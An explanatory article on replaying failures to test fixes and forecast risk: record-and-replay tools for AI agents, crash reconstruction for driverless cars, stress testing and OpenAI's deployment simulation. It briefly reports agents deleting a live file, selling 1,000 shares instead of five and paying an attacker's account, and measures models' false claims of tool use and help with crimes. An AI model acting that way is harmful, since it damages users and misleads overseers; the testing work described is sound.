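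Developers first mark each point where the outcome could vary, such as a model call, a tool call or a decision about the next step. Whenever the agent passes one of these points, Chronicle saves the input and output under a name and number, such as "planner 2" for the second call to the planning model. During a replay, Chronicle returns the recorded output for planner 2 without calling the model, unless the developer has set that call to run live.

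A replay that takes every output from the record tests only the ordinary code between the calls. Running one tool live tests that tool on the exact inputs that caused the incident.

SymTrace, the tool that Luan and colleagues built, divides the run more simply. It takes every step before a chosen one from the record, then runs that step and all later ones live. This reproduced the same failure in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for full reruns. It reproduced 52% of failures in all three attempts, compared with 41% for full reruns. The improvement was about 10 percentage points when the record supplied only two or three steps, but 26 points when it supplied at least nine. The unsuccessful attempts were due partly to the live steps, as in the Wikipedia example, and partly to mistakes by the model that judged whether two failures were the same.

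### Calls that the record does not contain

A repaired agent, or one with a new model, may make a call that isn't in the recording. Suppose the original refund agent looked up an order, and the new one first checks the customer's address. The replay software has no address to return, so the developer has to decide in advance how the software should handle such calls.

Chronicle stops with an error if the agent makes more or fewer calls of a given name than the record contains. It does not detect a change in the order of calls if the number of calls of each name stays the same. SymTrace is stricter, since it also compares the content of each request and stops at the first mismatch. Stopping is the safest choice for a regression test, because the developer learns that the record no longer fits the agent.

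*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for comparing agents, continues the replay and returns an error to the agent, so a model that finds a new and better route to the answer fails the task. The benchmark still uses replay because scores from live tools would depend on the day of the test.

When a call has no match in the recording, Nakajima's software stops in strict mode and makes a fresh call in permissive mode. A fresh call is harmless if it only requests text from a model, but one to a bank could move money. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) instead has a language model invent a plausible reply based on the eight most similar recorded calls. An invented reply may be adequate for a list of hotels, but the refund agent's developers would learn little from an invented address. The benchmark at least saves invented replies separately from real ones.

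When a tool can run in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its environment, the software can restore the sandbox to its recorded state and make the call there. *TVCACHE* (2026) does this for agents in training. The call then returns a real reply and harms nobody, but someone has to build the sandbox, and restoring it does not always work. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) reran the recorded commands from 94 coding runs in fresh sandboxes and reproduced 70 of the runs exactly. The other 24 printed values that differed from run to run.

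### A sale of 1,000 shares

Chawla and Koul demonstrate cut-point replay with an illustrative case of a trading agent, which AI Engineer's *Your Agent Failed in Prod. Good Luck Reproducing It* (2026), a write-up of their talk, describes in detail:

1. A customer asks the agent to sell about $1,000 of shares in a company called Acme. The price is $190 a share, so the agent should sell about five.
2. The planning model writes an order for 1,000 shares, because it copies the dollar amount into the field for the quantity.
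3. The order tool sells 1,000 shares, worth $190,000.
4. The broker's computer confirms the sale within 30 milliseconds and raises no alert, because the order was valid.
5. A second call to the model writes a reply to the customer.

The developers can find the mistake by working backwards through the record. The tool received a quantity of 1,000, which the planning model had already written in its output. The developers change the tool to limit the value of an order. The model can still make the same mistake, but the tool should now reject the order.

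To test the repair, they replay the incident with the planning model's output taken from the record, while the order tool and the second model call run live. The test needs one assertion, or condition for passing, which is that the tool blocked the order. The test fails with the old tool, which sells the shares, and passes with the repaired one.

The developers then save the record and the assertion with the agent's code and run the test after every change. If somebody later removes the limit by accident, the test fails again. A full rerun would not reliably catch the missing limit, because the planning model might correctly ask for five shares this time and the test would pass.

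The live tool has to connect to a simulated broker. Otherwise, a test of the faulty version would place a real order for 1,000 shares.

A limit on value also stops only large mistakes. With a $10,000 limit, for instance, a request to sell $20 of shares could still become an order to sell 20 shares, worth $3,800. To catch this, the tool would have to compare the order with what the customer asked for.

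### Results on six incidents

Chawla and Koul tested Chronicle on six small agents, each with its own recorded incident and repair.

| Incident | What went wrong | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The agent used the order number as the amount | Limit on the amount |
| Invoice | The agent sent the wrong currency | Currency check |
| Trade | The agent read dollars as shares | Limit on the value |
| Email | The message went to too many people | List of allowed recipients |
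| Payout | An attacker substituted another account | Account check |
| Deletion | The agent deleted a file in live use | Block on the deletion |

In all six cases, the test failed the faulty code and passed both the repaired code and a harmless edit of it. It also passed 30 other harmless changes in wording. For comparison, the researchers wrote tests that took every output, including the tool's, from the record. These tests never ran the tool and always returned the recorded mistake, so they failed all three versions of the code in every case.

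The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The tests detected 51 of them. Of the other 141 changes, 110 made no difference to the result on the recorded input, and 31 affected only details such as a status label. None let the recorded unsafe action through.

The 110 changes show that a single record covers little. If somebody mistakenly raises the order limit from $10,000 to $100,000, the tool still blocks the recorded order for $190,000, so the test passes, but a mistaken order for $50,000 would now go through. Developers can cover more cases by copying the record and changing the quantity so that some orders fall just above the limit and others just below it.

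Recording added about 23 microseconds to each call, and running all six tests took 3.6 milliseconds. The tests were this fast because a simple program supplied the agents with fixed replies in place of a real language model. Twenty full replays gave identical results, but Chawla and Koul point out that this checks the replay software and not how well it would work with a commercial model.

They also acknowledge that six three-step incidents, with no loops, retries or multiple agents, are a small sample. They wrote the incidents, repairs and assertions together, so the perfect score does not show how many faults the method would find elsewhere. Chronicle cannot yet record parallel tool calls or reproduce a recorded program error. If a payment tool reports a timeout as such an error, Chronicle could not replay an incident in which an agent pays an invoice twice. If developers forget to mark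 a call, it runs live without any check.

### Changing one step to test a cause

The cause of the trading mistake was easy to see, but many agents take dozens of steps before they fail. Developers often ask another language model to read the record and find the first mistake. Shen and colleagues tested this with four models and 47 failed coding runs. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and measured how often it went on to succeed. If V(t) is the chance of success after step t, the damage done by that step is:

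V(t − 1) − V(t)

The models named the step with the largest drop in the chance of success in only 7 of their 188 answers. The researchers also measured the chance of success just before and after 95 of the steps the models had blamed, and in 64 cases it did not fall. The position of the largest drop was uncertain in many runs, and in some the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. Measuring one run took 331 restarts on average, which is too many for routine use.

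In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) use replay to test a suspected cause with less computation. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, in which agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and correct stock records. After a failure, a second model reads the record and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue, repeating this process five times.

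The agent might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway. The software therefore also restarts the agent five times from the same step with its original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference between the two success rates:

score = successes with the new action/5 − successes with the original action/5

When Canale and Soulis restarted the agents from random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the runs succeeded. Without this placebo control, a useless diagnosis could have appeared to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

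In one of the tasks, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It failed because its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models proposed these changes:

| Proposed change | Models | Successes with change | Successes with placebo | Score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different email at step 43 | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Different email at step 43 | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
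| Look up an order at step 34 | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| Look up another order at step 34 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
| Different refund at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

The changed refund made the outcome worse, and replaying the run was the only way to measure this. But five attempts give only a rough estimate. If a change had no effect and three of the ten runs succeeded by chance, all three would be among the changed runs about 8% of the time.

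Across 62 failures, the models' average scores ranged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. No difference between models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, perhaps because those runs contained several separate mistakes.

A repair can succeed without identifying the original cause. Suppose an agent fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. A developer could repair the run by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the payment, and both changes would score well. But only reading the policy could prevent the same mistake with other customers.

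Finding a mistake afterwards is also easier for at least one model than preventing it. Canale and Soulis let some of the models watch the same failed runs step by step and replace one action before it took effect, without knowing how the run would end. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points on this task, compared with 45.2 when it looked for the mistake afterwards. The other three models that did both tasks showed no clear difference.

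All these results come from one simulated shop. One small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures, and the researchers kept only failures that occurred repeatedly. The method also needs an environment that developers can restore exactly, which is far easier for a simulated shop than for a real one with customers.

### Varied versions of a failed task

Replay shows what happened in one run, but developers also want to know whether the agent will make the same mistake on other tasks. In *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes a cause for a failure and then writes "sibling" tasks, which keep the suspected cause and change the other details. Suppose an agent adds up figures from a spreadsheet but stops without saving the report. A sibling task might ask it to query a database and save the answer in a different format. If the agent again stops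 without saving, the problem is probably not specific to spreadsheets.

The software accepts a new task only if a reference solution passes and doing nothing fails. The language model that wrote the task then reviews it in a separate session, checking for missing instructions and for shortcuts that would earn a pass without the intended work. Of 1,451 attempts to build a task, 349 failed the first check and the model rejected another 638 in review.

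The agent attempts each sibling task up to three times, and the error counts as recurring in that task if it appears at least once. Huang and colleagues attribute an error to the agent's general behaviour if it recurs in at least two thirds of three or more siblings. They tested 119 proposed causes:

| Result | Proposed causes |
|---|---|
| Error recurred in no sibling | 48 |
| Error recurred in some, but fewer than two thirds | 26 |
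| Error recurred in at least two thirds | 20 |
| Fewer than three siblings tested | 25 |

Among the 94 causes with enough siblings, about half the errors never recurred and only about a fifth met the standard for general behaviour. A developer who changed an agent's instructions after every failure would therefore often be responding to a quirk of one task or to a wrong explanation.

An error that does not recur may still be a general one that happens rarely. If an agent makes the error in 20% of runs, the chance that it never appears in nine attempts is 0.8^9, or about 13%. An error can also meet the standard without being very frequent. With three siblings and three attempts at each, an error that occurs in 30% of runs has about a 73% chance of recurring in at least two siblings. A language model judges whether two errors are the same, which adds some uncertainty.

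For the trading agent, siblings might include a request to buy $2,000 of gold, priced by the ounce, or to sell €500 of an investment fund. If the planning model again entered the amount of money in the quantity field, the developers should also change the order tool, for example by giving it separate fields for the amount of money and the number of units. They could then rerun the siblings to see whether the model still confuses the two, and keep the recorded sale as a check that the limit still works.

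## Reconstructing crashes and searching for near misses

Developers of driverless cars can replay failures too, but most fatal crashes involve human drivers, whose cars keep far less detailed records than a software agent's log. Engineers first have to work out what happened from the remaining evidence. They can then simulate the crash with driving software in place of one of the drivers and see whether the vehicles still collide.

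### Rebuilding a crash from the evidence

Engineers start with police reports, diagrams of the scene, photographs, witness statements and any surveillance video. Some cars also have an event data recorder, which stores details such as speed and braking from just before an impact. The engineers use this evidence to estimate each vehicle's position, speed and direction.

Video gives a fairly direct estimate of speed. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, divides the distance between two reference points by the time a car takes to travel between them:

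v = Δl × fps/n

Here Δl is the distance, n is the number of video frames and fps is the number of frames per second. A car that covers 12 metres in 20 frames, at 25 frames a second, is travelling at 15 metres a second. If the engineer miscounts by one frame, the estimate is off by about 5%.

Reconstructing a crash without video takes more guesswork. In *TRACE*, Salsabil and Elbaum (2026) turned written crash reports from the US road safety regulator into simulations. Their software takes the road layout from an online map, and a language model estimates where each vehicle started. Of 100 randomly chosen reports, they discarded 17 because the software cannot handle bridges and tunnels, and 18 because the information was incomplete or inconsistent. Of the remaining 65 simulations, 13 produced no collision, which left 52 that did.

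To count as a match, the simulated crash had to occur within 5 metres of the reported place. Each vehicle also had to be turning or going straight as reported, and to be hit within two "hours" of the reported point on a clock face with 12 at the front of the car. These criteria mainly check how the crash ended, which many combinations of speed and timing could produce. *Ozone* (2026), which describes a platform for transport research, therefore recommends treating such reconstructions as "report-consistent scenarios rather than measured ground truth".

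### Putting software in a driver's place

Waymo published an early study of this kind, *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021). It covers fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company was already running driverless taxis. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing the study's purpose or Waymo's involvement.

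The researchers gave each person a role. The initiator makes the first surprising move, such as turning left across oncoming traffic, and the responder has to react to it. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave them two tests for many of the crashes.

The software cannot simply start from the human driver's position. Suppose a man driving at 65 mph in a 45 mph zone is 300 metres from a junction. He reaches it in about 10 seconds and collides with a car that has run a stop sign. Software that keeps to the limit would take about 15 seconds, and the other car would be gone by then. The simulation would record an avoided crash without having tested the software's reactions.

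Scanlon and colleagues therefore shifted the timing. They calculated when the two vehicles would meet if neither reacted to the other. They then started Waymo's car far enough back that its sensors could not yet detect the other vehicle, and let it drive normally. This makes the test deliberately harsh, since on the real road a slower car might never have met the other vehicle.

The researchers put each simulation into one of four categories. A crash counted as avoided if the vehicles did not touch, reduced if they collided with a lower risk of serious injury than in the original, unchanged if the speeds and angles were much the same, and worse if the risk went up. For collisions between vehicles, the researchers calculated the risk mainly from the direction of the impact and the sudden change in each vehicle's speed, using statistics from past crashes. They ran every case five times and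 kept the worst result.

### The results from Chandler

Chandler had 107 fatal crashes between 2008 and 2017. The researchers left out cases with missing records, unsuitable vehicles such as motorcycles and lorries, and roads that were unmapped or had speed limits above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes and 91 roles to simulate.

| Role of Waymo's software | Simulations | Avoided | Reduced | Unchanged | Worse |
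|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

The perfect score for initiators is less impressive than it looks, because the original drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned without enough of a gap. Software that follows the rules and stays in its lane will avoid such crashes almost by definition. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that the result does not show what new kinds of crashes the software might cause. Records of human crashes contain nothing like what happened during the San Francisco power cut, when hundreds of driverless cars stopped in the streets.

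The responder tests are more informative. In 20 of the 32 avoided crashes, the software did not need to brake hard or swerve. In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, which a driver can do little about. The four reduced crashes all involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path. In one, the impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph and the risk of serious injury from 11% to 0.7%. In another, the speed fell only from 43 to 35 mph and the risk from 48% to 37%.

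The researchers reconstructed each crash in only one way, but tried several timings where they did not know when a traffic light had changed. They also simulated sensors with average performance. Some crashes were avoided only narrowly, so a slightly different speed or a late detection could have changed the outcome. The five runs of each case gave nearly identical results, but they all started from the same reconstruction, so they did not measure this uncertainty.

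### Comparisons with an attentive driver

The original drivers may have been drunk or distracted, so doing better than them is a low standard. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) used a model of a driver who is unimpaired and always watching the danger, which makes it more consistent than any human driver. They tested the model and Waymo's software in 16 conflicts from the Chandler crashes.

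The software prevented 12 of the 16 collisions and the model prevented 10. The software reduced the overall risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%, so the model left more than twice as much risk. The 16 conflicts appear to be the 12 crashes that the software avoided in the 2021 study by braking hard or swerving, and the 4 that it made less severe, because the counts match and the new study excluded cars hit from behind. If so, the new study adds a comparison with the model but no new crashes. A difference of two collisions is too small to be much of a guide to other crashes, although the software left a lower risk of injury than the model in every case.

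The comparison covers only the final seconds. According to Waymo's *Collision avoidance effectiveness*, the model behaves the same way as the software before the conflict, including driving at the same speed. Any earlier caution by the software therefore helps the model too, and a real attentive driver might have arrived faster.

Waymo also has a much larger set of tests. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix, 48% of which involve a possible conflict with a pedestrian or cyclist. Many of the scenarios come from Waymo's driving data, so they can include situations that do not appear in records of human crashes.

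Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, studied 32 fatal crashes involving lorries between Dallas and Houston, as Axios reported in *How Dallas became the proving ground for autonomous trucks* (2023). It considered 29 relevant to its business, and its software avoided all of them in simulation. Aurora explains in *Preventing fatal collisions* that its software could have been driving the vehicle that initiated the crash in each of these 29 cases. The perfect score therefore has the same weakness as Waymo's.

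Outsiders cannot repeat these tests without the companies' software. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers, instead studied crashes on real roads. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. This supports the general direction of Waymo's simulation results, but the study covers all crashes that people would typically report to the police. Only a tiny fraction of those are fatal, so the study cannot confirm the 82% success rate for responders.

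Another independent approach is to compare the types of crash that automated cars and human drivers have. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) sorts reports of automated-car crashes into the categories that the US government uses for crashes by human drivers. Developers could use such a comparison to find crash types missing from a test set based on human drivers.

### Road users who react

A reconstruction contains what everyone did in the original crash. If the software now drives differently, the other road users' recorded behaviour may no longer make sense. Replaying a software agent's recorded failure has a similar problem, because the recording has no reply to a call that the repaired agent makes for the first time.

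In fixed playback, everyone else repeats their recorded movements. Suppose two cars are travelling at 15 metres a second, one 15 metres behind the other. New software slows the front car to 10 metres a second for a pedestrian. The recorded car behind keeps going at 15 and runs into it within three seconds. A real driver would probably have braked, so the simulated collision is a false alarm.

Fixed playback can also hide a danger. Most of the surrounding traffic is missing from the Chandler reconstructions, so a car can swerve into an empty lane where it might have hit somebody on the real road. The researchers also assumed that the other party never reacted to Waymo's car, even if that person had braked in the original crash. They consider this assumption generally conservative because real drivers often try to avoid a collision, but a driver can also swerve in the wrong direction.

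In a reactive simulation, a model of human behaviour controls the other road users, so the result depends heavily on that model. Suppose two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 15 metres a second, and the one in front brakes to a stop. If the car behind can brake equally hard, its driver must react within one second to avoid a collision. If every simulated driver reacts in 0.8 seconds, the test will never produce a collision, and if they all take 1.5 seconds, it always will. Testers need a realistic range of reaction times, including those of drivers looking at their phones.

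Waymo has combined the two methods. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes simulations of what its cars would have done if a test driver had not taken over. The software first simulates only Waymo's car and checks whether its path overlaps with anyone else's recorded position. If necessary, it then simulates the others' reactions using a model of normal human behaviour. This keeps as much of the recording as possible, but it could miss collisions that a reaction would cause.

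Researchers can check whether simulated people behave like real ones on average. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, whose simulated drivers brake harder as the collision approaches, as drivers do in real crashes. In two rival programs, the simulated drivers mostly accelerated into the conflict. A car that avoids drivers like these has handled a situation that may seldom occur on the road.

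Nobody can check an individual case this way, because each real event has only one outcome. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) avoids this problem by running the same simulated world several times and changing what the car does. But the other vehicle follows a fixed script, so the benchmark does not test whether a model can predict human reactions. A cautious developer would run each crash with both fixed and reactive road users, and investigate any case where the outcomes differ.

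### Measuring near misses

The usual measure of a near miss is time to collision, the distance between two road users divided by the speed at which they are closing. If a car is 20 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster, the time to collision is 4 seconds. Testers generally record the lowest value in each run.

Zhou uses a generalised version that also works for vehicles approaching at an angle:

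GTTC = −D/D′

D is the distance between the closest points of the two vehicles, and D′ is the rate at which that distance changes. D′ is negative when the vehicles are approaching each other, so the result is positive. If the distance is constant or growing, the measure does not apply.

To test Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, Zhou started with real rear-end crashes in China. The reconstructions gave realistic ranges for the speeds of the two cars, the gap between them and how hard the front car brakes. Dividing these ranges into steps gave 60,480 combinations. The table shows the results of 11,000 random tests with Apollo driving the rear car.

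| Lowest GTTC | Zhou's category | Share of random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Crash | 4.4% |
| Up to 0.5 seconds | Near crash | 3.0% |
| 0.5 to 1 second | High risk | 2.5% |
| 1 to 2 seconds | Risk | 8.9% |
| Over 2 seconds | Risk-free | 81.3% |

These bands are convenient for sorting results, but Zhou does not show how often events in each band lead to crashes on real roads. The ratio of crashes to near crashes clearly depends on the situations tested, since crashes outnumbered near crashes in these tests, while near misses are far more common in everyday driving. Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi (2025) add that, more generally, it is unclear how artificial critical scenarios relate to real crashes and near crashes involving driverless cars.

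To predict crashes from near misses, a developer would need evidence that software versions or junctions with more near misses later have more crashes. A software update could still change that relationship. For example, a version that brakes earlier for pedestrians may have fewer near misses in front but more collisions from behind.

Time to collision also misses some dangers. A car following one metre behind another at the same speed on a motorway has no time to collision, because the gap is not closing. A value of 0.5 seconds can mean a 1-metre gap closing at 2 metres a second in a car park or a 10-metre gap closing at 20 metres a second, and the second collision would be far worse. Testers should therefore also record the gap and the likely severity.

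Near misses are still a good place to start looking for failures. In the Chandler cases with small margins, for example, a slightly later reaction or a higher speed might have caused a collision.

### Searching around a known crash

Random testing mostly covers safe situations. Zhou's search program instead changes one scenario at a time and keeps the change if it lowers the time to collision. It sometimes accepts a safer scenario so that it does not get stuck around one crash. About 23% of its tests ended in a crash, compared with 4.4% of random tests.

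The program was looking for crashes, so the 23% reflects its search and is not a measure of the car's safety. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a well-known ranking, for a similar reason. The ranking adds up failures, but there is no explanation of how its mix of tests relates to how often such situations occur in real traffic. According to an analysis the paper cites, the ranking also counts many failures that were not the tested car's fault.

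Some of the collisions that a search finds are impossible to avoid, and developers can learn little from a crash in which another car swerves into theirs at the last moment. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026) reports results for a search program that uses language models. In one setting, the tested car could have avoided 40% of the collisions found with the simulator's basic built-in driver and 84% of those found with a driver trained by machine learning.

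### Adaptive stress testing

Failures also differ in how likely they are. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable sequence of events that ends in failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing* and use it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

The method needs a simulator and a probability for each disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a pilot's decision to turn. At each step, a search program chooses a disturbance x, given the current state s of the simulation, and receives a reward:

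- log p(x|s) for each step along the way, where p(x|s) is the probability of the disturbance
- a bonus, R_E, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is how far the run was from failure

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one failure needs three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each. The product is 0.001 and the logarithms add up to −6.9. Another failure needs two disturbances with a probability of 0.5 each and one with a probability of 0.001. The product is 0.00025 and the logarithms add up to −8.3, so the program ranks the first failure higher. Before the program has found any failures, the penalty d lets it distinguish near misses from wide ones.

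The program tries many sequences and uses more of its later runs on the choices that have scored highest, while still exploring new ones. It does not need access to the system's internals. At each step it can choose just the starting number, or seed, for the simulator's random-number generator. Reusing the same seeds reproduces a failure, so developers can keep it as a regression test.

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The simulated pilots took five seconds to follow the first instruction and three seconds to follow later ones.

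The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. In one, the aircraft passed through the same altitude after the system had given its first instruction but before the pilots responded. One pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft, and the system's change of direction came too late. Random sampling found no failures in the same computing time on a laptop.

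With three aircraft, the search found failures in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these failures, the aircraft sent each other conflicting messages about who should climb, and all three ended up with the same instruction. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. Other failures happened only when a pilot suddenly flew towards another aircraft. The designers could have made the system intervene earlier, but it would then have given pilots more unnecessary alerts. Knowing how unlikely such a manoeuvre is helps the designers decide whether earlier intervention is worthwhile.

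The method can also compare two systems by searching for cases in which only one of them fails. Lee and colleagues searched from 2,700 starting positions and found 28 encounters in which only ACAS X failed, from 10 of those positions, and 39 in which only TCAS failed, from 22. ACAS X, the new system, was safer overall, but developers who looked only at the average would have missed the encounters in which it was worse.

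The find rate of 18% is not a failure rate, because the program was steering the pilots towards trouble. A later version of ACAS X had a near mid-air collision in only about 0.017% of nearly six million ordinary simulated encounters. The most probable failure can be a small part of the total risk if thousands of others are only slightly less probable. A search that finds no failures may still have missed one.

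### Importance sampling

To estimate how often a system fails, testers can use importance sampling. They make dangerous conditions more common in the test than in real life, then give each failure a weight to correct for this:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failed runs

Here n is the number of runs, p(x) is the probability of the conditions x in real use, and q(x) is their probability in the test.

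Suppose the car in front brakes very hard in one of every 1,000 approaches, and the driving software crashes its own car in 5% of those cases and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000 approaches. A test of 1,000 ordinary approaches would include about one with hard braking and probably no crash.

The testers instead make the car in front brake hard in half of the 1,000 runs. They can expect about 500 cases of hard braking and 25 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 25 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.00005, which is correct. The typical error is about 20% of the estimate. Ordinary random testing would need about 500,000 runs to be as precise.

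The estimate becomes unreliable if the test makes an important failure rarer than it is in real life. Suppose that a load also falls off the vehicle in front in one of every 10,000 approaches, and that the software crashes in half of these cases. These crashes double the true crash rate to one in 10,000. The testers were thinking only about braking, and their simulator drops a load in one of every 100,000 runs. In about 99.5% of such tests, no crash with a falling load occurs and the estimate is about half of the true rate. In the rest, a single crash with a falling load has a weight of 0.0001/0.00001 = 10, and the estimate jumps to about 100 times the true rate.

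Testers can check for dominant weights with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 25 crashes of equal weight, it is 25. With one more crash that has a weight of 10, it falls to about 1, because the estimate then depends almost entirely on one run. But if the falling load never appears, the effective sample size is still 25, and testers won't notice from it that anything is missing. It is safer to list the known kinds of failure first, perhaps with adaptive stress testing, and to make all of them common in the test.

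Another problem is that the weights multiply from step to step in long simulations. If each of 50 steps has a ratio of 1.2, the run's total weight is about 9,100. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* describes one remedy, subset simulation, which splits a rare failure into a chain of more common events. If one in ten approaches becomes risky, one in ten of those becomes a near miss and one in ten of those becomes a crash, the crash rate is one in 1,000. Testers can estimate each of these three rates separately from a moderate number of runs.

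None of these methods can correct a wrong value of p(x). If the testers assume that drivers brake hard in one of every 1,000 approaches but the true rate is one in 500, crashes from hard braking are twice as common as the testers calculated, however many simulations they ran.

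## Replaying ordinary conversations to forecast failures

To estimate a failure rate, testers need to know how often each situation arises in real use. A chatbot's developers can learn this from their records of what people ask it. OpenAI uses such records to forecast how often a new model will misbehave after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, called Deployment Simulation. Most of the conversations it replays went well the first time, whereas developers who replay an agent's failure start from a run that went wrong.

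### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model. Cut each one off after one of the user's messages and discard the rest.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Use software to search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Have a language model grade every reply against a fixed description of each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
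5. After the release, grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asked the old model for train times and then for the cheapest fare. The testers keep the conversation through the question about the fare, delete the old model's answer and let the new model reply. If 20 of 200,000 replies produced this way contain an invented fact, the testers forecast 10 such replies per 100,000.

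The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content, help with crimes and false claims about using a tool. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the real rates. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

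OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of 10 and a real rate of 15 give an error of 1.5. The median error was also 1.5, though the worst errors can be roughly ten times as large. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but GPT-5.4's real rates ranged from about 2 to over 300 per 100,000 replies. Over such a wide range, forecasts can correlate strongly with real rates even if they miss many of the changes from one model to the next.

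### What past failures can predict

OpenAI also tests new models on Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. The set works much like a regression test suite, so the study also measures how well replayed failures predict failures in real use.

The comparison covers nine kinds of forbidden content across three releases, or 27 changes from one model to the next. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these and Challenging Prompts in 7. In the other 14 cases, where the rate changed less, Deployment Simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, little better than chance.

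The table shows four of the changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The real and simulated rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column gives the share of Challenging Prompts that led to an unsafe reply.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate | Simulated rate | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1% → 5.7% |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0% → 0% |
| Help with violent crime | 24.9 → 15.9 | 26.2 → 15.9 | 2.1% → 2.9% |
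| Help with non-violent crime | 13.2 → 11.4 | 19.7 → 12.0 | 7.7% → 0% |

Extremism accounts for three of the old set's six wrong predictions. No model gave an unsafe reply to the set's extremism prompts, so the set predicted no change at any of the three releases. Without extremism, the simulation predicted correctly in 9 of 10 cases and the old set in 7 of 10, a gap too small to prove much. But once every model passes a set of old failures, developers can no longer use that set to compare models.

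The last row shows a different problem. GPT-5.4 passed every old prompt about non-violent crime. To turn such scores into forecasts, the researchers fitted a formula for each kind of misbehaviour:

log q = α log x + β

Here q is the real rate and x is the failure rate on the old prompts. The constants α and β come from only three earlier models. For GPT-5.4, the formula forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 11.4.

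Suppose, for example, that 20 of every 100,000 messages are unusual prompts on which the old model fails half the time, and that it fails on one in 10,000 of the rest. Each group then causes about 10 failures. The developers save the roughly 20 prompts that led to failures, about half of them unusual and half ordinary.

Now suppose that a new model handles the unusual prompts perfectly but fails on five in 10,000 ordinary ones, five times the old model's rate. It will almost certainly pass all 20 saved prompts, because the 10 ordinary ones rarely cause a second failure. But in real use it fails about 50 times per 100,000 messages, compared with 20 for the old model.

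Developers can use the saved prompts to check whether the new model repeats the old failures, but not to estimate how often it fails in general, because the prompts leave out nearly all the messages that the old model handled well. To forecast that rate, developers also need a random sample of those messages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with a later model, warns that error rates on Challenging Prompts do not represent average use.

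### Compared with assuming no change

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Deployment Simulation did not clearly beat this forecast for GPT-5.4. It scored better on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, which means a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

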